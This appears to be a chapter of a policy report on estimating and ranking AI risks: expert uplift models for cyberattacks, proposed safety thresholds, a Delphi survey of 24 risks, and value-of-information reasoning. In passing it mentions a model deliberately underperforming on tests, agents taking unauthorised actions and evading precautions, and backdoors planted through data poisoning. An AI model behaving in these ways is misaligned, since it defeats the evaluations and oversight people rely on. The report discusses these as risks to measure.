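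No single term dominated across the scenarios. Unlike in the invented example, the number of attempts per attacker was never the most important term, and the reasons given included the risk of arrest and a lack of infrastructure. Microsoft's later account of ARTEX, in which AI sped up scanning and password guessing, is a reason to check that finding again.

Human experts estimated AI's effect in only one scenario, the ransomware attack on a smaller company. Murray and colleagues invited 43 experts, and nine took part. For the other eight scenarios, they used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to simulate five security experts with different backgrounds, and one human expert reviewed the answers. On the ransomware scenario, which both groups estimated, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average and never more than 15% away. Their estimates of quantities, such as the number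 of attackers or the damage per attack, were often lower than the human estimates, by up to 70%.

These gaps multiply, so if the simulated experts put the number of attackers, the attempts and the damage each at half the human figures, their total would be one eighth as large. The human experts' estimates of AI's effect on total harm were sometimes more than ten times the simulated experts' estimates. Murray and colleagues therefore advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers, though they think the models can help to set priorities. Using the models to set priorities still assumes that the simulated experts are about equally wrong in every scenario.

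### A common limit for all companies

An estimate of harm can guide a decision only if somebody has decided how much harm is too much. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the safety policies of 12 AI companies against 65 criteria. All 12 scored below 25% on defining the risk they would accept, often because they relied on words such as "severe" without a measurable condition. The scorers work at SaferAI, and their criteria reward the practices it recommends, but anyone can check whether a policy sets a numerical limit on risk.

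Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, tried to turn AI companies' different limits on misuse into a single limit. OpenAI's limits for hacking describe what a model can do, Google DeepMind's refers to added harm, and Anthropic's policy had no formal limit for hacking. Anterola and colleagues converted the limits into expected yearly harm so they could compare them. They started from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world $500 billion a year, with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion, and divided it among ten kinds of attack. For each kind, they guessed how many extra attacks a model like Claude Mythos Preview would make possible and how many would succeed. They then multiplied the extra harm by a factor for how easily criminals could access the model.

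| Who can use the model | Extra harm per year | Range as the $500 billion varies |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone, with open weights | $135.8 billion | $27.2–271.6 billion |
| Any customer | $67.9 billion | $13.6–135.8 billion |
| Any customer, with safety filters | $39.3 billion | $7.9–78.7 billion |
| Approved customers only | $0.32 billion | $0.06–0.63 billion |
| The developer's own staff | Under $0.01 billion | Under $0.01 billion |

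Anterola and colleagues say that apart from the $500 billion, the inputs are mostly their own illustrative guesses. They compare the results with the $1 billion figure in a Californian AI safety law, although the law refers to a single incident and their results cover a whole year. To bring the result below $1 billion, a developer would have to limit criminals to about 1.5% of the effective access they would have if anyone could buy it.

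The figures depend little on what the model can do. About $50 billion of the $67.9 billion comes from phishing, invoice fraud and other common crimes, and the estimate is still $49.9 billion for a model that never completes The Last Ones, AISI's simulated corporate network. The calculation also leaves out any benefit defenders get from AI. If defensive AI prevented three quarters of the extra common crime, the total would fall to $30.7 billion.

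For the attacks that do depend on the test, Anterola and colleagues took Mythos Preview's 6 successes in 10 attempts on The Last Ones as a 60% chance of success against real companies. Multiplying the chances of success at each stage, as Murray's method does, gave them 8.4%, a sevenfold difference that they don't resolve. The Last Ones had no active defenders, so 60% is probably too high for a well-guarded company.

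Anterola and colleagues propose that a company would have to add safeguards once a model can complete The Last Ones within 100 million tokens, because no model had done so before 2026. This limit doesn't use the dollar figures. Two further limits would cover finding unknown flaws and breaking into well-defended networks without human help. The first limit is easy to check, but its protection against reacting to one lucky success fails. It requires the lower end of a confidence interval to be above zero, and with the type of interval they chose, a single success is always enough. A model that succeeds 5% of the time would cross the limit in 40% of ten-attempt tests and 92% of fifty-attempt tests, so companies would have to agree on the number of attempts.

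### Why there is no number for biological weapons

Anterola and colleagues set up the same formula for biological weapons, with casualties in place of dollars, but did not calculate a result. Sophisticated biological attacks have been so rare in modern times that nobody can count how many people try or how often they succeed. Every term would be a guess that no record of past attacks could correct. Most AI tests cover planning and knowledge, where some models already score near the maximum, and no test for the later practical stages is widely accepted.

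Anthropic has run the trials that come closest to covering a whole attack. Claude Opus 4 multiplied experts' scores on written protocols by 1.82 and Opus 4.5 by 1.97, just short of the doubling Anthropic had set as a warning level. Testers then judged Opus 4.6 slightly less helpful. The figures have no confidence intervals and outsiders can't repeat the trials, so the changes between models may be noise.

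Anterola and colleagues describe a possible limit for when better evidence exists. It would apply if simulations showed that AI help with the difficult practical stages multiplied the chance of success by an agreed amount, such as two. They exclude help with planning because they think it changes little while the practical stages remain hard. The absolute increase is indeed small. If planning succeeds half the time and the later stages together succeed 1% of the time, perfect help with planning raises the overall chance from 0.5% to 1%. But that still doubles the chance, which matters a great deal for a weapon that could kill thousands.

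### How far the numbers can be trusted

Critics of such models object that they make guesses look precise. The objection is fair for the $67.9 billion figure, which has three significant digits but rests on a starting value uncertain by a factor of ten. Murray and colleagues reply that a number is easier to prove wrong than a word like "significantly". If a model predicts a tenfold rise in damage and yearly losses barely change, its makers have to revise it. Experts can also identify exactly which term they disagree about. These are good reasons to use numbers, but the ranges cover only the experts' uncertainty about the terms in the model. The totals would be too low if attackers use methods the model doesn't list, and too high if defenders adapt.

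The link between scores and harm is the weakest part of the estimate, because experts have to guess it. Murray and colleagues point out that the nuclear industry also relies on structured expert judgement. As a check, they secretly changed three of twelve baseline probabilities before sending them to a reviewer, who objected to all three. This shows that one reviewer knew the baseline well, but it doesn't test guesses about AI. In the hacking study, one expert gave the same estimate for the easiest and the hardest task, and another gave a figure that was a third of the baseline. Experts can also be wrong as a group, like those who expected about five times as many AI-assisted successes as Hong and colleagues found in their laboratory trial.

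Murray and colleagues also want to register predictions before other researchers run uplift studies. One of their models already predicts that each ransomware gang will launch noticeably more attacks once AI can solve all of BountyBench. Companies that track criminals could check this, although defences and other AI models will also be changing.

Saturation is a practical problem for any estimate that depends on a test. Cybench was far from saturated when Murray and colleagues chose it, but by July 2026 Anterola and colleagues were excluding it because the best score had reached about 93%. Replacing the test means asking the experts again, which can take up to a month of part-time work for each scenario. Simulated experts would be faster, but they are the least proven part of the method. A model that deliberately did badly in tests would lower every estimate at once, and Murray and colleagues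 think that if the chance of such underperformance were modelled explicitly, it would outweigh every other uncertainty.

### Disasters that averages hide

Suppose one kind of attack happens 100 times a year and costs $1 million each time, while another has a one-in-1,000 chance each year of costing $100 billion. Both have an expected harm of $100 million a year. A country can budget for the first, but the second could ruin it and would most likely not appear in ten years of records.

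Murray and colleagues accept that their method probably underestimates risks of the second kind, and recommend modelling extreme losses separately. Their simulation varies the experts' estimates of the average yearly loss, but doesn't model how losses differ from year to year. If 10% of the runs exceed $1 billion, there is an estimated 10% chance that the yearly average is above $1 billion. A government preparing for a catastrophe needs a different figure, the chance of losing that much next year.

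Harm from attacks that have never happened is even harder to estimate, because the baseline is zero and multiplying it by any amount of uplift still gives zero. The modellers would have to guess the number of future attackers directly. They hope to extend the method to loss of control, where comparing against a world without AI is meaningless, but so far they have tested it in depth only on hacking.

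## Ranking risks by severity, measurability and addressability

Researchers have most of the inputs they need to estimate expected harm from hacking, but lack them for most other AI risks. A government weighing hacking against biological weapons and unemployment may therefore ask experts to compare them. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 experts from 37 countries to compare 24 risks. MIT FutureTech, a research group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, led the work with the University of Queensland. Commonwealth Bank of Australia paid for the study and reviewed its design, but did not influence the analysis.

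### How the experts ranked 24 risks

The study used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read each other's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. The three rounds ran from September to November 2025, and 214 people completed all of them. Experts rated the severity only of risks they said they knew about, so the number of raters ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for AI's lack of transparency.

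In the question published by MIT FutureTech, experts each divided 100 points among five levels of harm (negligible, minor, substantial, severe and catastrophic) according to how likely a given risk was to cause each level between 2025 and 2030. They assumed "business as usual", meaning that companies and governments would add no new measures against AI risks. The catastrophic level covered more than a million deaths, losses of $100 billion or more, or comparable damage such as a global collapse of democracy.

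The ranking uses mean severity, a weighted average in which negligible harm counts as 1 and catastrophic harm as 5. These five risks ranked highest.

| Risk | Mean severity | Chance of catastrophe by 2030 (95% interval) | Chance with mitigation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities, such as deception or weapons design | 3.49 | 21.5% (16.9–26.4%) | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics, or a race that leads to unsafe releases | 3.49 | 16.6% (12.0–21.6%) | 7% |
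| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% (15.1–27.5%) | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% (12.1–24.8%) | 11% |
| False or misleading information | 3.44 | 12.8% (8.9–18.1%) | 5–10% |

Overreliance on AI ranked 20th of the 24. AI welfare, the possible mistreatment of AI systems that can suffer, also scored low, but Saeri and colleagues warn against drawing conclusions from that score because their scale had no category for harm to AI systems and the experts struggled to adapt it.

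In a separate question, every expert saw all 24 risks and was asked to pick the three that worried them most. Only 27% of the experts picked the top risk, weapons and cyberattacks, and 24% picked power centralisation, which came second. Overreliance rose to eighth place. The two questions differ in who answered them and what they measured, so neither ranking is simply the correct one.

Experts also rated severity assuming that organisations and governments made "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" against the risks. This lowered the mean severity of every risk by 0.36 to 0.53 points. Five risks stayed above a 10% chance of catastrophe: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and power centralisation.

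The largest drops in percentage points were mostly among the risks that started highest, partly because those could fall further. In relative terms, competitive dynamics fell by nearly 60% and power centralisation by about 40%. These figures are not estimates of how well particular policies would work. Saeri and colleagues described the mitigations only briefly, so one expert may have pictured a licensing law while another pictured better company guidelines.

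### Why every risk came out above 5%

Even with mitigation, the experts gave all 24 risks at least a 5% chance of catastrophe within five years. The threshold is easier to reach than the word "catastrophe" suggests. Experts considered ten kinds of harm and were told to use the highest level that any one kind might reach. A loss of $100 billion is less than a thousandth of the world's yearly output, and the question did not specify whether it had to come from a single event.

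One expert thought it would be extremely difficult to keep the cost of discrimination by biased models under $20 billion a year with pragmatic measures alone. At that rate, the cost would reach $100 billion in five years, even if nothing happened that most people would call a catastrophe. Saeri and colleagues had already raised the financial threshold from $10 billion because some of the risks cause more damage than that every year.

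Averaging also pushes the figures up. If 90 experts out of 100 see no chance of catastrophe and the other ten put it at 60%, the mean is 6%. Saeri and colleagues report that the experts disagreed most about the catastrophic end of the scale. The format may have added a little more, since people who have to spread points over five boxes tend to put some in each.

The mix of participants may also have skewed the ratings. The researchers invited 826 people directly or through colleagues, and 163 of them completed the survey. Others joined through a public form and professional networks. People who volunteer for a study of AI risk are probably more worried about it than those who don't, and these volunteers rated the risks they knew best. Specialists also tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than forecasters with good track records do.

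### What expert probabilities can support

The survey is good evidence of which dangers informed people take seriously and where they disagree, but it does not establish a precise ranking. The first three risks have the same mean severity to two decimal places, and the intervals for all five estimated probabilities of catastrophe overlap.

The order also depends on the scale. Mean severity treats the step from severe to catastrophic as no bigger than the step from negligible to minor. MIT FutureTech's *Severity × Likelihood* explains the calculation with an invented risk that has a 20% chance of negligible harm, 30% of minor, 30% of substantial, 15% of severe and 5% of catastrophic:

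0.20 × 1 + 0.30 × 2 + 0.30 × 3 + 0.15 × 4 + 0.05 × 5 = 2.55

Another invented risk has chances of 5%, 25%, 50%, 20% and 0% for the five severity levels, from negligible to catastrophic. Its mean severity is 2.85, so it ranks above the first risk. The order reverses if each score is replaced with the smallest financial loss at that level, from nothing for negligible harm to $100 billion for catastrophic harm. The expected loss is then about $5 billion for the first risk and $20 million for the second, a ratio of nearly 250.

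A similar pattern appears in the real data. AI pursuing its own goals was not among the top five risks by mean severity, but its chance of catastrophe under business as usual was about 17%, well above the 12.8% for false information.

MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026) points out that the 24 probabilities can't be combined into one. The risks overlap heavily. If they were independent, 18 of them at 10% each would imply an 85% chance of at least one catastrophe by 2030. But a biological weapon designed with AI would count under both weapons and dangerous capabilities, and a race between companies would make both risks more likely. In Burnham's *These are the most urgent AI risks, according to 272 experts*, Peter Slattery, one of the researchers, calls competitive dynamics "an instrumental risk that creates other risks".

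The study's web page, MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, goes further than the data allow. It argues that most risk frameworks would call a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years "intolerable", but such frameworks assume that the probability is a reasonable estimate of how often the event would happen. Saeri and colleagues state in a footnote that their probabilities summarise belief and are not calibrated to real frequencies. They add that the figures agree with forecasting platforms to within a factor of ten, so a 10% chance might really be 1%. A 1% chance of a million deaths would still be intolerable, but a 1% chance of losing $100 billion would be much less alarming, and the figures don't show which of these the experts had in mind.

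The judgements also date from late 2025, before Claude Mythos Preview, the ARTEX attacks and the Hugging Face break-in. On the five levels of evidence, they count as argued scenarios, although many of the people who made them are very knowledgeable.

### Six risks compared

Saeri and colleagues did not ask how easily anyone could reduce each risk, which they acknowledge as a limitation. Decision-makers need to know this and how well each risk can be measured. The table covers both for six risks and gives the latest direction of each indicator. The last column lists findings that should change a risk's place in the ranking.

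| Risk | Level of evidence | Best indicator and its direction | Most useful known measure, and who can take it | What would move it up or down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI-assisted intrusion | Measured harm, though AI's share of it is unknown | Success on AISI's simulated networks: rising fast | Installing security updates within hours and taking unneeded systems offline (network owners) | Up: models beat active defenders. Down: they fail against them |
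| Software supply-chain compromise | Measured harm | Confirmed intrusions per malicious release: too few cases for a trend | Revoking exposed keys at once (software maintainers) | Up: agents install packages that nobody checks. Down: most users delay new releases |
| Data poisoning | Test of a model | Poisoned documents needed for a backdoor: flat as models grow | Recording where fine-tuning data came from (AI developers) | Up: someone finds a planted backdoor in a commercial model. Down: a scanner reliably detects unknown triggers |
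| Abrupt end to scaling | Argued scenario, with good data on the inputs | Growth in the computing power of chips sold: slower than in 2023, still about 2.5 times a year | Testing whether lenders could survive a crash (financial regulators) | Up: borrowing grows while customers' spending stalls. Down: AI income pays for new data centres |
| Biological uplift | Measured help to people, with an inconclusive result | Beginners' success in the laboratory with and without AI: unknown for current models | Screening orders for synthetic DNA (the companies that make it) | Up: a larger trial finds that AI doubles success. Down: it finds no difference |
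| Loss of control | Argued scenario for a takeover, documented for one small incident | Unauthorised actions by agents, and the time before anyone notices: no consistent count | Containing agents during tests (AI developers) | Up: agents evade precautions that stopped earlier ones. Down: incidents become rarer as models improve |

The experts in the Delphi study gave most of the responsibility for AI risks to governments and the developers of general-purpose models, and rated users and the wider public as the most vulnerable. The first two rows don't fit that pattern well. A developer can restrict its own model, but it can't install updates on somebody else's server or revoke another company's keys, and criminals can use cheap open models instead. Many of those at risk from intrusion and supply-chain attacks can do a good deal to protect themselves.

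DNA screening is useful even though the evidence on whether AI helps people make biological weapons is weak. Many manufacturers already check orders against lists of dangerous sequences, and the check works the same way whether the customer learned what to order from a chatbot, a textbook or a colleague.

### Why a single list misleads

An obvious way to rank the risks is to score each from 1 to 5 on severity, measurability and addressability, then add up the scores. The scores below are rough, illustrative judgements, and another analyst would choose somewhat different ones.

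| Risk | Severity | Measurability | Addressability | Total | Total if severity counts three times |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supply-chain compromise | 2 | 5 | 5 | 12 | 16 |
| AI-assisted intrusion | 3 | 4 | 4 | 11 | 17 |
| Biological uplift | 5 | 2 | 3 | 10 | 20 |
| Abrupt end to scaling | 3 | 4 | 2 | 9 | 15 |
| Loss of control | 5 | 1 | 2 | 8 | 18 |
| Data poisoning | 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 | 10 |

If severity, measurability and addressability get equal weight, supply-chain compromise ranks first and loss of control fifth. If severity counts three times as much as each of the others, biological uplift ranks first, loss of control second and supply-chain compromise fourth. Biological uplift moves into first place once severity counts more than about 1.7 times as much as each of the others. The evidence doesn't determine how much weight severity should get, so two people who agree on every score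 could still rank the risks differently.

A worse defect is that the total ranks loss of control low partly because nobody can measure it well, which doesn't make the danger any smaller. If researchers found a better way to count incidents, its total would rise even if the count showed that they were rarer than people feared.

A single item in a list of risks can also cover very different dangers. Chin compares six catastrophic risks on seven dimensions, including intent and reach, and separates a sudden loss of control from a gradual one. Containing agents during tests might prevent a sudden loss, but it would not prevent a gradual one, in which people hand over more and more decisions to AI for convenience.

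### Two lists

Severity, measurability and addressability describe different things about a risk, so it makes more sense to keep two lists than one ranking. The "Act now" list is for risks that are both measured and addressable, and the "Measure next" list is for risks that may be severe but that nobody can yet measure well.

AI-assisted intrusion comes first on the act-now list. It threatens almost every organisation, remedies exist, and open models may match GPT-6.2 Astra's hacking ability during 2027, which gives defenders a rough deadline. Supply-chain compromise comes second, because the main remedy costs little and a few maintainers can protect thousands of users. DNA screening and containing agents during tests, which address other risks, also belong on the list because they are cheap enough to justify before anybody knows how large those risks are.

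For the measure-next list, the order should depend on the value of better information. Evidence is worth paying for to the extent that it might change a decision. Suppose a safeguard costs *c* and would prevent a loss of *L* if a danger is real, and that the chance of its being real is *p*. Without more evidence, the best choice costs whichever is smaller, the safeguard or the expected loss. Someone who knew the truth would pay for the safeguard only if the danger was real. The difference is the most that an answer could be worth:

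value of knowing = min(c, p × L) − p × c

Suppose a $2 billion safeguard would prevent a $50 billion loss. If the loss has a 4% chance of happening, knowing in advance whether it will happen is worth $1.92 billion. That knowledge is worth about $0.8 billion at 60%, when buying the safeguard is clearly right, and under $50 million at 0.1%, when buying it is clearly wrong. Information is most valuable when the decision is close. A real study is worth less than these figures because it never gives a certain answer.

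No one has good enough figures to put the four remaining risks through the formula, but its logic suggests an order.

1. **Biological uplift.** The 2025 laboratory trial was too small to settle how much AI helps beginners. Developers and governments have to decide how tightly to restrict the strongest models, and a larger trial could change that decision in either direction.
2. **Loss of control.** Letting outside investigators search the logs of past tests would probably cost less than that trial. It comes second because a clean search would leave most people's plans unchanged, although the discovery of a long-hidden intrusion would change a great many.
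3. **An abrupt end to scaling.** The figures on chips and power are already good. Regulators need to learn who has lent money for data centres and how much those lenders could lose.
4. **Data poisoning.** Developers should record the sources of their fine-tuning data whatever the size of the risk, so a better estimate would change little for now.

Expert surveys could help refine this order if they asked about the benefit of research as well as the size of the danger. O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) surveyed 53 experts about a list of 105 research options in AI reliability and security, because nobody was sure which would reduce risk most per extra dollar. Such ratings are still judgements and share many of the weaknesses of the Delphi figures.

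### Does this favour whatever is easy to count?

The most serious objection to ranking risks this way is that it favors risks that leave countable records, such as failed logins and downloads, over risks that don't, such as a slow loss of democratic control. The single list above has this problem because measurability adds to a risk's total. The two lists avoid this particular problem because poor measurement moves a risk to a different list without lowering its rank.

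The objection still applies in two places, and the first is the choice of risks. Power centralisation came fourth in the Delphi study and second among the experts' main worries, but it is missing from the tables above. It has no agreed indicator, though the share of the world's AI computing power held by the two or three largest developers would be a reasonable start. Such lists should therefore begin with the risks people fear, and the search for indicators should come afterwards.

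The other is money. Work on the act-now list produces results an official can show to a minister, such as the number of servers with the latest updates. Research on a rare catastrophe may produce nothing visible for years, so it is easy to cut. Putting a risk on the "measure next" list could then mean doing nothing about it. A government can guard against this by reserving a fixed part of its budget for that list and setting a date on which it will decide with whatever evidence it has.

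### The evidence dilemma

Bengio and colleagues call the underlying problem the "evidence dilemma". AI develops quickly while evidence about its risks emerges slowly. Governments that act early may lock in measures that don't work, but waiting may leave people unprotected.

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, worry more about waiting for evidence. They argue that a very high standard of proof leads to systematic neglect of some risks, and point out that calls for "evidence-based" policy were used as a delaying tactic in the debates over tobacco in the 1960s and fossil fuels in the 1980s. They propose starting with regulation that produces evidence. They list 15 goals for it, including model registers, incident reports and whistleblower protection, and find that none of the seven jurisdictions they examined has adopted all 15.

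In *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy*, published in *Science*, Bommasani and colleagues (2025) argue that AI policy should be based on scientific understanding rather than hype. This protects the public from measures that only sound protective. They also think policy should speed up the production of evidence through testing before release, more openness about companies' safety practices, monitoring for harm after release, and legal protection for outside researchers.

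The two papers therefore agree on much of what a government should do this year. They differ more in emphasis, over how much proof a government needs before restricting developers. Casper and colleagues have the stronger argument when the developer holds the evidence. If a company can withhold its records, as Anthropic did with part of METR's evidence, and so keep a risk on the measure-next list, requiring proof rewards the company for withholding them. A sensible rule would bar developers from citing a lack of evidence that they have refused to release.

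Elsewhere, the right standard of evidence depends on what a measure costs. In the example above, the $2 billion safeguard is worth buying once the chance of a $50 billion loss exceeds 4%, so it doesn't require proof. The general threshold is the cost divided by the loss, *c* / *L*. DNA screening is cheap compared with an epidemic, so weak evidence is enough to justify it.

Halting the training of more powerful models is a harder case. Suppose a halt would cost $1 trillion, including lost benefits, and would certainly prevent a $50 trillion catastrophe. The threshold would be 2%. Christiano's September estimate of a 4% chance of catastrophic loss of control within a year would exceed it, but an estimate of 0.1% would not. Bommasani and colleagues' caution matters most here, because no measurement yet supports one estimate over the other, and an advocate who is free to choose *L* can justify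 almost any policy.
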